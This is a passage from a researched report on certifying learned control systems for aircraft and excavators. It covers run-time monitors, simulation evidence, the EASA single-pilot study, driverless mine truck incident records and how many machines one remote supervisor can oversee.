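Other software reliability researchers have reached similar conclusions. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood calls the reliability levels that can be justified scientifically "relatively modest". IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level. As *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* points out, the standard also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

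This argument applies to scripted software as much as to learned control. Regulators accepted the flight software of today's airliners on evidence of how engineers had designed and checked it, without billions of hours of testing before the planes carried passengers. That kind of design evidence is hard to produce for learned control.

### Tracing each line to a requirement

Aviation software has development assurance levels. Higher levels require more checking, and level A is the strictest. Under the 2011 guidance, the main system on an aircraft of the Caravan's class needs level B if its failure would be catastrophic and level C if its failure would be major. The FAA's *Computing System Safety* (2021) applies a similar principle to launch software, basing the requirements for each item on how critical it is.

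Developers of aircraft software have to connect what it does to written requirements and test each one, as Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains. For example, a requirement may be to abandon a landing if the aircraft is more than 10 metres off the centreline. An engineer can point to the line of code that checks the distance and test it at 9.9 and 10.1 metres. Checkers also work backwards from the code, and developers have to explain or remove any line that serves no requirement.

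In a neural network that looks for vehicles on the runway, no line of code specifies how to recognise one. Engineers can trace the code that multiplies the network's numbers, but the same code would run if the network had learned to recognise cats. Engineers also normally check that the tests have exercised every part of the program, but this check loses most of its value because one camera image can exercise nearly all of it.

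Regulators and industry agree on this difficulty. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) notes that the usual methods assume a designer can explain every aspect of a system. SAE International and EUROCAE, a European body that writes standards for aviation equipment, make the same point about tracing in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation on a planned standard.

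Tracing shows that software does what engineers required, but the requirement may be wrong, as it was when Kairos's safety system destroyed a healthy rocket. With a learned model, engineers instead have to show that its training and test data cover the conditions it will operate in. For this reason, EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, treats the selection and labelling of data as part of the safety evidence.

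### Simple designs and run-time monitors

One answer is to avoid learned control wherever a failure would be serious. Johnson and Butler's *Design for Validation* argues that engineers can verify a system mathematically only if they design it for that purpose, with few interacting parts. Reliable's decision to keep AI off its Caravan follows the same logic. This approach means giving up tasks that rules handle badly, such as recognising vehicles in camera images.

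Run-time assurance lets engineers use a complex controller without proving everything about it. A simple monitor checks each movement against a safety rule. If the movement would break the rule, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a simple backup. Engineers then concentrate their proof on the monitor, the backup and the switch to the backup. ASTM has a standard for this approach in aircraft, and *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) considers it for learned systems.

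Take an excavator with a learned digging controller, working near Ana's gas main. The site plan has a boundary around the pipe. The monitor must step in while the bucket can still stop short of that boundary. If the bucket moves at 0.5 metres per second, the machine takes 0.2 seconds to respond and the brakes slow the bucket by 1 metre per second every second, the stopping distance is

0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5² ÷ (2 × 1) = 0.225 metres

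or 22.5 centimetres. The monitor needs no knowledge of why the learned controller chose the movement.

Suppose the controller starts to move the bucket over the boundary once every 100 hours, and the monitor misses one such movement in 100,000. The bucket then crosses the boundary about once in 10 million hours. To support the monitor's miss rate with trials alone, engineers would need to run about 300,000 trials without a miss. At five seconds each, the trials would take 17 days of continuous running, or less on a fast computer. Getting the same evidence by watching the excavator dig would take about 30 million hours.

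The monitor can still fail if its inputs are wrong, such as a false satellite position. If a camera misses a person, the monitor will miss them too unless it has another way of detecting people. On an aircraft, a sudden change of controller a few metres above the runway could itself cause an accident. Run-time assurance therefore works best for dangers that engineers can express as a measurable limit, on machines, such as excavators, that can usually take a safe action at any moment.

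### Simulation

Simulation can concentrate on the rare situations that could lead to an accident. Suppose an aircraft has a close encounter with another once in 1,000 flight hours. A million simulated encounters then represent a billion flight hours. If none ends in a collision, the 95% upper bound on the collision rate is 3 in a million per encounter, or 3 in a billion per flight hour.

This result depends on how well the simulated encounters represent real ones. Suppose the simulation contains no white gliders against bright cloud, but they make up 1 in every 10,000 real encounters, the detector always misses them, and a collision follows each time. The real collision rate would then be at least 1 in 10 million per hour, more than 30 times the calculated bound. Companies therefore have to compare simulations with real flights, as Reliable did when it flew prearranged encounters at Hollister.

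Simulation also saves less time when the software runs continuously. Butler and Finelli calculated that engineers could test a system in 16 days if it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second. But a flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so testing it at the same speed would save no time.

### Removing the operator in stages

Companies can also collect evidence in service while a person is still on hand to limit the harm. Daleo reports that Reliable Robotics plans to introduce its system with one pilot on board. If 100 Caravans each flew 1,000 hours a year with the system, they would reach 300,000 hours in three years. That could support a claim that they crash no more often than other small aircraft, although the pilots' presence would weaken the claim. The same fleet would need 3,000 years to reach the 300 million hours needed to show that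 a single catastrophic failure is rare enough.

The next stage can take place where a crash would probably hurt nobody. If a company can show only that its aircraft crashes less than once in 100,000 flight hours, but 1 crash in 100 on a desert route would injure someone on the ground, the risk of such an injury on that route is below 1 in 10 million per flight hour. The company can then move to busier routes as evidence accumulates.

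In its roadmap, the FAA favours this approach for AI, starting with lower-risk uses. EASA has worked on certifying an AI-based traffic detector, with continuous safety assessment once it is in service, according to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*.

Staged release has a weakness when the operator leaves. Years of flights with a pilot show how often the pilot steps in, but not how the aircraft would cope if nobody could step in. Companies can reduce this uncertainty by replaying every takeover in simulation and by telling safety pilots not to intervene during planned failures at a safe height.

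### Aviation's unfinished rules for learned systems

Aviation has no finished general standard for certifying learned systems. The planned standard, called ARP6983 by SAE and ED-324 by EUROCAE, drew about 1,800 comments in its first SAE ballot. As of August 2025, the two bodies aimed to publish it in June 2026. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page, which covers the group in charge, still lists it as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026.

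The first edition will also be narrow. According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the draft covers only models that engineers train on labelled examples and that don't change in service. It stops at level C. On an aircraft of the Caravan's class, that limit would rule out a learned model as the main system wherever its failure would be catastrophic. A model could still help find obstacles on a taxiway if missing one would have milder effects. Controllers that learn by trial and error, like the one ETH Zurich trained to fill buckets, would have to wait for a later edition. EUROCAE plans a preparatory report on them for mid-2027.

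EASA is further along with general rules than with rules for particular aircraft. It published its first proposal in November 2025, covering AI that assists people or works with them. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet replied to them in September. A second proposal will apply the framework to individual parts of aviation. In June EASA (2026) also released draft guidance on "advanced automation", in which the person may be remote or absent. A fully autonomous aircraft with learned control would need this category, which is the least settled. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA's roadmap puts fully autonomous airliners at around 2050.

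The FAA has set no such date. Its roadmap separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed after training, from "learning" AI, which continues to adapt in service. Engineers can at least test the version of a learned system that will fly, but a learning system may change after the test. The FAA also holds the designer responsible for the behaviour of either kind.

The same roadmap describes machine learning as the source of the risk models in ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that looks up its advice in a table. This suggests that the FAA can accept a table whose entries nobody wrote by hand, if it is fixed and engineers can test it thoroughly. A network that interprets camera images is a harder case because it can receive far more kinds of input.

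### Rules for autonomous machinery

Excavator makers need fewer approvals before they sell a machine. The braking and remote-stop requirements described earlier come from ISO 17757. Its 2019 edition was published before building sites used excavators controlled by end-to-end learned models, so makers have to look elsewhere for ways to test these models.

The European Union's new Machinery Regulation is due to apply from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess machine-learning systems with "self-evolving behaviour" that perform a safety function. A learned model that recognises people and halts an excavator could fall under this rule, while one that only chooses how to fill the bucket might not. Lawyers may also dispute whether a model that stays fixed after training is "self-evolving".

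The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI that serves as a safety component in products covered by other EU laws. These duties were delayed and will now apply from 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). In civil aviation, the Act works mainly through the sector's own rules, which EASA is drafting.

The Machinery Regulation still provides for a human operator. Where relevant, autonomous mobile machines must have a supervisory function that lets a person receive information remotely, stop and restart the machine, or move it to a safe position.

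## Whether a human operator adds safety or takes it away

Keeping a person in charge of a machine makes it safer only if that person prevents more accidents than they cause. The founders and the unions disagree about whether pilots do, and pilots' mistakes are much easier to count than the accidents they prevent.

### Accidents attributed to human error

*A Human Error Approach to Aviation Accident Analysis*, a textbook, cites estimates from the research literature that attribute 70 to 80% of aviation accidents "at least in part" to human error. That figure includes accidents that also had other causes. If a sensor freezes, the autopilot switches off and the pilot then makes a wrong movement, the accident counts towards the 70 to 80%, although it would not have happened without the frozen sensor. If investigators list every cause, the shares for people, equipment and weather can add up to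 well over 100%.

The figure also doesn't measure how many accidents removing pilots would prevent. Designers, mechanics and air traffic controllers make errors too, and removing the pilot gives some of them more chances to make one. The engineers of the Kairos rocket set a bad limit, and the rocket was destroyed with nobody at its controls.

Human error can account for a high share of accidents even if pilots are not getting worse. If manufacturers made equipment that never failed and pilots stayed the same, there would be fewer accidents, but human error would account for nearly all of them.

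### Problems that crews fix

In *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) report that up to 80% of accidents involve human error. They object to using this figure to argue for removing people, because accidents are a small and unrepresentative sample of what crews do. The NASA-led team looked for evidence of useful actions in sources such as interviews, incident reports and flight recordings, focusing on how people anticipate problems, monitor a situation, respond to it and learn from it.

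An Air Line Pilots Association white paper on reduced crews cites audit data showing that pilots deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of normal flights. In these audits, trained observers ride in the cockpit and note what goes wrong and how the crew responds. The union has an interest in a high number, but the Volpe Center, a US government research centre, also found in a study for the FAA that pilots regularly face malfunctions on normal flights.

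An invented example shows what the 20% could mean. Suppose airlines make 10 million flights and have 10 accidents, 8 of them involving pilot error. Crews would deal with malfunctions on 2 million of those flights. Most would be minor, such as a failed pump that has a spare. But if more than

8 ÷ 2,000,000 = 1 in 250,000

of them would have ended in an accident without a crew, the pilots prevented more accidents than they contributed to. A fair comparison would also credit the software that replaced them, since it could handle many of the malfunctions itself.

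Nobody knows the real fraction. After a crash, investigators have wreckage and recordings, and the law usually requires them to find the causes. If a captain takes extra fuel because the forecast looks doubtful, and then needs it, the flight lands and no investigation follows. Airlines analyse flight recordings in bulk, but mostly to find flights that broke a limit, such as by descending too steeply. If a crew sees a problem coming and slows down early, the recording looks like that of a normal flight.

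Investigators fully examine a rescue mainly when something has gone badly wrong. In November 2010 an engine burst on a Qantas Airbus A380 shortly after it left Singapore, and the crew landed the plane with everyone on board alive. Even then, investigators can't repeat the flight without the pilots to see whether software would have coped. The cockpit also held five pilots, so the landing doesn't show how one or two would have managed.

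### The European study of flights with one pilot at the controls

Airbus and Dassault asked EASA in 2017 to examine whether airliners could fly with one pilot at the controls, according to Forbes BiH's *Da li će putnički avioni sa jednim pilotom postati stvarnost*. EASA later commissioned a study led by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. Its main question was whether letting one pilot sleep during the cruise while the other flew alone could be as safe as keeping both in the cockpit throughout the flight.

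*Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) examines about 25 situations, such as a fuel leak, smoke or a sick passenger, and how each would change if one pilot were asleep. It draws on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a survey of European pilots and two simulator experiments.

#### The night-shift experiment

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia”* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in an Airbus A320 simulator in Braunschweig, Germany. Crews arrived at three in the morning after less than four hours' sleep on average. From half past six, the captain flew alone while the first officer slept in the next seat. Two captains flew alone for the planned two and a half hours. After 67 minutes, the researchers told the other three that the destination airport had closed, so each captain had to wake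 the first officer. Three minutes later, the simulator produced an engine fire. The first two crews had the same fire about 40 minutes after the first officer had returned to duty.

Four of the five captains reported high fatigue while they were alone, and several thought they had briefly fallen asleep. The crews with a newly woken first officer fought the fire almost as quickly as the others, releasing the first extinguisher after an average of 1.2 minutes, compared with 1.0. But one of the three woken first officers did not think he was fit to act, so his captain had to do both jobs.

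Five crews are too few for a statistical test. The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions but struggled to find volunteers. The final report's statement that 80% of crews reported high fatigue is therefore based on four captains, who weren't allowed the coffee and snacks that normally help them stay awake.

#### The wrong airport

The other experiment took place in an A350 simulator in Munich in September 2024. The "resting" pilot waited in a briefing room or at a coffee bar instead of sleeping, according to *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Rutten, Niedermeier and Buch, 2025). The pilot left in the cockpit had to deal with a passenger's worsening illness on one simulated flight and the failure of two hydraulic systems on another. When the pilot called for help, a researcher brought the colleague back within about two minutes.

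One pilot chose the wrong airport for the sick passenger, and the crew corrected the mistake only after the other pilot returned. The final report treats this as a sign of how vulnerable one person's decisions are. This is a single case, but the second pilot in this experiment helped correct an error, as the unions say second pilots do.

Returning pilots were supposed to stay out of decisions for 15 minutes, to allow for the grogginess that follows sleep. Most crews found this rule hard to follow. Earlier research suggests that this grogginess can last up to 35 minutes, but a sleeping pilot has only 15 to 30 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask if the aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure at 35,000 feet.

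#### Incapacity and cross-checking

A pilot who becomes ill may not collapse visibly. In a 1971 simulator study, pilots took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a colleague was subtly incapacitated. Rutten and colleagues found no equipment that could detect this as well as another pilot. A camera can track drooping eyelids, but it may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. Software can look for illogical inputs, but a pilot may make no inputs for long periods of the cruise. If a flight attendant checked every 15 minutes, a collapse would go unnoticed for 7.5 minutes on average. Many cargo flights have no attendants.

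The researchers also found nothing that could fully replace two pilots checking each other's work. Software can check some predictable tasks, but the lone pilot has to check their own reasoning on other decisions.

The researchers concluded that equal safety cannot currently be demonstrated, which is a weaker finding than that such flights are dangerous. They mostly assessed today's cockpits, because manufacturers had not shared details of the equipment they were developing to support a lone pilot.

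Many of the problems the study found arise because the remaining pilot is human and can doze off, faint or need the toilet, which healthy pilots visit about every two hours. Software does none of these things, so the study gives good reason to doubt a flight that depends on one tired pilot but is less relevant to an aircraft that can finish the flight without a pilot. The makers of such an aircraft would still have to replace the crew's judgement, for example in choosing where to land after a hydraulic failure.

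### What regulators and Airbus have done since

EASA described the result as "aligned with expectations". It now wants manufacturers to develop new cockpit technology, such as systems that monitor a pilot's alertness, and prove its benefit on two-pilot flights before the agency will consider smaller crews. The unions had argued for much the same order of steps.

AFM.aero's *European regulator halts single-pilot certification efforts amid safety and technology concerns* (2025) describes the decision as a temporary pause, while Dubois's *EASA-Commissioned Report Renews Single-Pilot Operations Debate* calls it a change of heart. According to Forbes BiH, Airbus said in 2017 that the technology would be ready on some of its aircraft by 2025.

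In October 2026 Airbus's research arm, Airbus UpNext, finished a three-year trial of AI assistance for aircraft on the ground, with 500 hours of testing (Comoglio, 2026, *Airbus UpNext Completes Optimate Automated Ground Operations Campaign*). Such assistance could help a crew of two as well as a crew of one.

Regulators are encouraging automation too, though not necessarily with fewer pilots. In June 2026 the FAA and EASA agreed to speed up the introduction of automated cockpit technology (AVweb, *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals*, 2026). In September the FAA ended a 40-year-old exemption that had let one pilot fly certain small Cessna Citation jets, affecting about 1,250 aircraft (Comoglio, *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, 2026).

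### Why watching a machine is hard

The lone captains in Braunschweig were bored as well as tired. They rated their workload as low because the autopilot did most of the flying. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described their position in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She argued that designers who consider people unreliable automate as much as they can and leave the operator the tasks they can't automate. The operator must also watch the automated part and take over if it fails, which people do badly.

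Attention fades when little happens. In the 1940s the British psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and occasionally made a double step. They missed about one in six double steps in the first half hour and about one in four after that. Bainbridge used such research to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot effectively watch an uneventful display for much longer than half an hour.

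Skills also fade without practice. The FAA estimates that airliners use automation for 90% of their flight time, according to *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards*, a US government audit. The auditors noted that pilots who usually rely on automation can make errors when something unexpected happens or they have to fly by hand. A working group that studied 26 accidents involving automation found that pilots had let their basic manual skills erode, as reported in Wings' *Is automation eroding pilots' skills*. Bainbridge saw that the problem could get worse with time, because the first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, but their successors may never have done so.

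A person who takes over also has to work out what is going on. Bainbridge mentioned plant operators who arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A pilot whose autopilot has just switched off must act while still working out what is happening.

#### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The autopilot needed reliable speed readings, so it switched off. The aircraft was in level flight, and the crew mainly had to keep it there. Instead, the pilot at the controls raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift to hold it up.

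Valid speed readings returned within about a minute, but the crew never recognised the stall. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot switched off, killing all 228 people on board.

French investigators found that the two pilots in the cockpit had no training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. The captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half into the emergency and had little time to understand it. The stall warning added to the confusion. It stopped when the measured speed became too low for the software to process as valid, and started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

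An analyst could count this accident as human error, equipment failure or both. Crews of other Airbus aircraft had lost their speed readings in much the same way and flown on safely, but those flights attracted far less attention. The accident is also poor evidence that a second pilot is enough, since two were at the controls throughout. Software that held the nose and engine power steady for a minute would probably have prevented the crash.

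#### A supervisor with little to do

The same problems affect someone who watches an excavator or a cargo aircraft on a screen. Suppose a machine has a dangerous failure once in 1,000 hours, and its supervisor works 2,000 hours a year. The supervisor faces two failures a year and, with that practice, catches nine out of ten. The machine then causes harm about once in 10,000 hours.

Now suppose engineers make the machine 100 times more reliable. The supervisor can expect one failure in 50 years, and after years of boredom might have only a 50% chance of catching it. Harm would then occur about once in 200,000 hours, which is a great improvement. But if the company still assumes the supervisor catches nine out of ten failures, it will calculate that harm occurs once in a million hours and underestimate the risk by a factor of five.

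A supervisor's presence is weak evidence of safety unless the company also shows how often that person notices a failure in time. Airlines have pilots practice rare emergencies in simulators, and other companies could test their supervisors in the same way, with unexpected failures. Having someone to talk to may also help supervisors stay alert. One tired captain in Braunschweig felt more alert once his first officer was back on duty and they had things to discuss.

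### The accident record of driverless mine trucks

Driverless mine trucks allow a more direct comparison because some mines have used them alongside trucks with drivers. *An Evaluation of Driverless Haul Truck Incidents on a Mine Site* (2020), a doctoral thesis, was the first study of its kind, according to its abstract.

One mine in Western Australia has used driverless trucks since 2013, and its records include 998 safety incidents. From the 2014 to the 2018 financial year, driverless trucks averaged 866 incidents per million hours, about 11% fewer than the 968 for trucks with drivers. If each kind of truck accounted for half of the 998 incidents, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in twelve. With any other split, chance would produce such a gap more often.

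The causes changed more than the rate. The most common hazard for trucks with drivers was the driver's lack of awareness, whereas for driverless trucks it was the condition of the road. Removing the driver removes the risk of inattention on a night shift, but it also removes someone who may notice a soft patch or a fallen rock and steer around it.

Automation might also prevent some reversing accidents. In *Collision data highlights safety lessons* (2019), the state's mining regulator, DMIRS, introduced a study of all the vehicle collisions that mines reported over two years. Resources Review reports that vehicles were reversing in 42 of the collisions, and that poor visibility or communication played a part in two-thirds of those 42. Rear sensors on a truck and a control system that tracks nearby vehicles could help with both problems, though a person driving the other vehicle could still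 make a mistake.

#### New kinds of accident

Some accidents happen because the control system and the people on the ground have different information. WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 226* describes a water cart that collided with a driverless truck at an intersection that existed only in the control system. No sign or marking on the ground warned the cart's driver that a truck might turn there.

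In another case, two driverless trucks stopped, as designed, when the trailer that provided their wireless network broke down. Two workers went to drive them away by hand, but the trucks moved forward while the workers were trying to climb aboard (WorkSafe Western Australia's *Mines Safety Significant Incident Report No. 286*). WorkSafe recommended that mines define the states in which people may approach a truck and make those states recognisable in the field. A parked truck with a driver in the cab doesn't pose this problem, because the driver can tell a colleague that it is safe to approach.

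Driverless trucks can also lose control in bad weather. At BHP's Jimblebar mine, an unloaded one lost its grip as a storm passed and slid into the path of a loaded one, according to AMSJ's *WA regulator examining autonomous truck incident*. A careful driver might have slowed down earlier, or might have slid as well. But neither truck had anyone in the cab, so the collision put no driver at risk. A count of incidents doesn't reflect this benefit, because it treats a crash between two driverless trucks the same as one between two trucks with drivers.

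#### Limits of the comparison

The two incident rates may not measure quite the same thing. A control system can log every sudden stop, whereas a driver may not report a near miss. Driverless trucks may also have better roads and less mixed traffic. If so, part of the 11% difference comes from those conditions rather than from the absence of a driver.

People also help run driverless trucks. Fully Loaded reports that after two of Fortescue's driverless trucks collided at low speed, the regulator pointed out that operators in control rooms at the mine and in Perth control such systems, and said they must check local conditions. In the water cart accident, a control room operator had directed the truck to make the turn. The figures from the mine therefore compare trucks that have a driver in each cab with trucks that a team supervises remotely, so they can't show how safe the trucks would be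 with nobody supervising them.

No comparable figures for autonomous excavators appear to be public. Without Bedrock's operating hours, even a complete list of incidents would not give a rate. Useful figures could also take a long time to collect. If excavators had incidents about as often as the trucks at that mine, showing an 11% difference with 95% confidence would take roughly 680,000 hours of operation with drivers and another 680,000 without. A fleet of 20 autonomous excavators, each working 2,000 hours a year, would need 17 years to complete the hours without drivers.

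## Whether one person can supervise many machines from a distance

Moving an operator from a cab to a desk saves no labour if that person still looks after a single machine. The saving depends on the supervision ratio, the number of machines each person supervises. If each person supervises four machines instead of one, a company needs 75% fewer supervisor hours per machine, and with ten it needs 90% fewer. Going from ten to twenty saves only another 5% of the original hours.

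The value of that last 5% depends on how much the machine's work is worth. Suppose a remote pilot costs $60 an hour and each drone makes three deliveries an hour. Supervision costs $20 a delivery with one drone per pilot, $5 with four and $1 with twenty. An excavator may do hundreds of dollars' worth of digging in an hour, so its owner gains little from having each operator supervise more than a few machines.

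A delivery company needs each pilot to supervise more drones. Walsh (2026), in *Zipline Seeks FAA Approval For 130,000 Daily Drone Deliveries In Arizona*, reports a plan for flights across Phoenix and Tucson. If each flight took 20 minutes and the company spread them over 16 hours, about 2,700 drones would be in the air at once. Supervising them would take nearly 680 pilots on duty if each handled four drones, or about 135 if each handled twenty.

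### Driving an excavator through a screen

In teleoperation, a person at a desk controls every movement, so the machine needs a constant fast link and each person can drive only one machine at a time. In remote supervision, the machine sends short status messages while it works, and the link needs to carry live video and commands only when the machine signals that it needs help or the supervisor wants to look.

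Delay is the main difficulty with teleoperation. It adds to the lag in the excavator's hydraulics, so the bucket travels even further before a correction takes effect. Distance usually causes little of the delay. A signal in optical fibre would cover the 2,323 miles between Joby's Caravan and its remote pilot in only about 0.02 seconds. Compressing the video and passing it through busy networks usually take longer. The exception is a link through a satellite in geostationary orbit, 36,000 kilometres up, which adds about a quarter of a second each way.

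Even short delays slow people down. In *Lag as a Determinant of Human Performance in Interactive Systems* (1993), MacKenzie and Ware found that people pointing at targets on a computer screen took 64% longer and made about three times as many errors with a delay of 0.225 seconds. The effect on digging may be smaller, because an excavator moves more slowly than a hand with a mouse. With longer delays, people change their method. In the 1960s William Ferrell, an engineer at MIT, found that people working a remote arm moved it a little, waited to see the result and then moved it again. If an excavator operator has to pause ten times for a second each during a scoop that would otherwise take 20 seconds, the scoop takes 30 seconds and output falls by a third.

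The driver also loses depth perception. Suppose a camera in the cab is 2.5 metres above the ground and the bucket's teeth are 6 metres ahead, 30 centimetres up. By similar triangles, the line from the camera through the teeth meets the ground at

6 × 2.5 ÷ (2.5 − 0.3) ≈ 6.8 metres

In a flat picture, the raised teeth look as if they are touching the ground 80 centimetres further away. A driver in the cab can tell the difference by using both eyes and moving their head. A second camera at the side also helps, but it gives the remote driver two pictures to watch.

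Japanese contractors have worked by remote control since 1994 at Mount Unzen, a volcano where debris flows could kill a driver. Engineers in Japan often estimate that a remotely driven machine does around 60% as much work as one with its driver on board. That loss is acceptable at a site that dangerous, but on an ordinary site remote control would cost more than it saved unless the machine could work without its driver for most of the day.

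### Ten machines, one supervisor

Suppose ten excavators work by themselves, and each asks for help about every two hours, for six minutes on average. That makes five calls an hour and

5 × 6 = 30 minutes

of help, so one supervisor is busy about half the time. This sounds comfortable, but the calls don't arrive in turn. If they come at random, more than four in ten arrive while the supervisor is helping another machine, and the average wait across all calls is about four minutes.

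With twenty excavators, the same calculation gives 60 minutes of help in every hour. The queue doesn't grow for ever, because a waiting machine can't get stuck again, but the average wait rises to about 17 minutes. A contractor might still accept this, because a stopped excavator can wait and the delay matters only for what it costs. Each excavator would lose only about 23 minutes in every 143, so twenty with one supervisor would dig about 1.8 times as much as ten.

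An aircraft flying at 150 knots covers 10 nautical miles in four minutes. If a pilot supervised just two aircraft that needed help as often as these excavators, about one call in twenty would come while the pilot was busy with the other aircraft. Sharing a pool of supervisors makes this less likely. If three people supervised ten aircraft, about one call in 140 would come while all three were busy. With five people for the same ten aircraft, this would fall to about one in 40,000, but the supervision ratio would still be only two aircraft per person.

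Cargo aircraft also need attention much more often than once in two hours, because an air traffic controller may speak to the pilot every few minutes. Two controllers on different frequencies can call two of a remote pilot's aircraft at the same moment, and both expect an answer within seconds. Until controllers send instructions digitally, radio calls may limit how many aircraft one pilot can supervise more than the flying does.

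### When every machine calls at once

All these figures assume that each machine needs help independently of the others. A thunderstorm, a network failure or jammed satellite signals can stop a whole fleet at once. If ten excavators need help at the same time, the last waits 54 minutes, and the contractor loses some digging time. With ten aircraft, the pool of five supervisors can help only five at first, and each of the others flies 15 nautical miles during its six-minute wait.

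An aircraft in a shared fleet therefore needs a safe course of action that it can follow without a reply, such as circling, diverting or landing. The company can also launch fewer aircraft when the forecast is doubtful, or keep spare supervisors on call, though either measure lowers the average number of aircraft per supervisor. Under Part 108, a drone rule that the FAA has proposed, a company could not give a supervisor more aircraft than that person can safely manage "under normal and emergency conditions", according to a summary by the aviation lawyer Nilsson (2025) in *The BVLOS Rulemaking*. A supervisor can manage fewer aircraft in an emergency, so a company that tested its staff only in normal conditions would set the limit too high.

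### What happens when the link fails

An uncrewed aircraft treats its link as lost, and starts its emergency plan, after a set time without a signal. Engineers have to choose that time carefully, because a one-second limit would trigger the plan at every brief dropout, while a one-minute limit would let an aircraft at 150 knots fly 2.5 nautical miles before the plan started.

When a remotely piloted aircraft loses its control link, it usually follows a plan that the pilot loaded before take-off. It may continue along its route, return, land, or circle at a chosen point while it tries to reconnect. Air traffic controllers need to know beforehand which of these to expect so that they can keep other traffic away. The aircraft's transponder can also switch to code 7400, which tells controllers that the link is lost. On flights like Joby's, the remote pilot talks to controllers through the aircraft's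 radio, so losing the link can also cut off the conversation, and the pilot then has to telephone them.

While the link is down, nobody on the ground can approve a turn to avoid another aircraft, so detect and avoid has to work without a person, even if a pilot normally takes part. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* mentions a report in which the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found gaps in the FAA's planning for communications and collision avoidance between crewed and uncrewed aircraft.

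A remotely supervised excavator usually detects a lost link by monitoring a regular "heartbeat" signal, and it stops if several beats in a row fail to arrive. Lowering a raised bucket before stopping is safer still, provided nobody is underneath. In principle, a machine with good sensors could carry on digging without the link, but its supervisor could not stop it remotely, so this makes sense only where people cannot come near.

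A link also gives an outsider something to attack. Someone who took it over could send false commands, and if one control room serves a hundred machines, a single break-in could affect them all. Companies defend against this by encrypting the link, checking who sent each command and having the machine refuse commands outside its limits. Under the proposed Part 108, drone companies would need written cybersecurity policies, and manufacturers would have to protect their aircraft from deliberate electronic interference, according to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*. (BVLOS stands for "beyond visual line of sight".)

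### Ratios in use and ratios in plans

The clearest approved figure is four drones per pilot. *The BVLOS revolution continues*, a sponsored article by Skydio, which makes the drones, says that in September 2025 the FAA allowed one Las Vegas police pilot to oversee up to four at once. The New York Power Authority received a similar approval in January 2026, and 12 more police agencies followed. A pilot can, for example, start four inspections along pre-programmed routes or send a fresh drone to relieve one with a low battery. The approvals don't show how often pilots reach the maximum of four.

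Delivery companies also have permission to fly more than one drone per pilot. The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* for Zipline lets a remote pilot fly more than one drone at once, beyond the pilot's sight, and a similar *Certificate of Waiver* covers Wing. Manna's *Certificate of Waiver* allows several drones per pilot and flights over people. All three waivers date from 2025.

In Japan, Kajima has described having about three control-room staff oversee 14 automated machines at the Naruse Dam, or nearly five machines each. The machines' work is unusually regular, so they should need help less often than excavators in natural ground. Bedrock's and Gravis's excavator fleets are still only planned.

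Trials of large cargo aircraft have needed more people than an ordinary flight. One pilot can fly a Caravan full of parcels, but Joby's Caravan in Hawaii had a safety pilot on board and a remote crew in Guam, although Clouse quotes the chief science adviser of the Pacific Air Forces as saying manpower is one of the command's challenges. There appears to be no public approval for one remote pilot to command several Caravans at once.

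| Machines | People and machines | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Police and utility drones, United States | 1 pilot, up to 4 drones | Approved, 2025–2026 |
| Zipline, Wing and Manna drones | 1 pilot, more than 1 drone | Approved, 2025 |
| Kajima's dam builders | About 3 staff, 14 machines | Used, according to the company |
| Gravis and Bedrock excavators | 1 person, several machines | Planned |
| Joby's Caravan in Hawaii | Remote crew and safety pilot, 1 aircraft | Trial, 2025 |

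Rose's promise that one pilot could conduct many more flights a day doesn't require the pilot to supervise more than one aircraft at a time. A pilot who now flies two one-hour legs and waits all day at a small airport in between could instead work from a ground station, finishing one flight in New Mexico and starting another in Colorado ten minutes later. Six flights a day would triple the pilot's output. For companies with large aircraft, this saving is probably easier to defend to a regulator than one that depends on a pilot supervising several aircraft at once.

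### Who is in command

Under American aviation law, every flight has a pilot in command, who is directly responsible for the aircraft and has the final say over it. That pilot can be on the ground, as on Joby's flights. On scheduled airline flights, an aircraft dispatcher on the ground has joint responsibility with the pilot in command, according to an FAA text in the Federal Register. Dispatchers look after many flights at once, but each flight has its own crew to handle an emergency.

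The present rules for small drones (Part 107) also put responsibility on one person. They normally forbid anyone to fly more than one drone at a time, which is why the delivery companies needed waivers. DroneLife points out that individuals bore all the responsibility even when they flew for a company, and that company-wide waivers had to be in one person's name. This is why Zipline's waiver names a single "responsible person".

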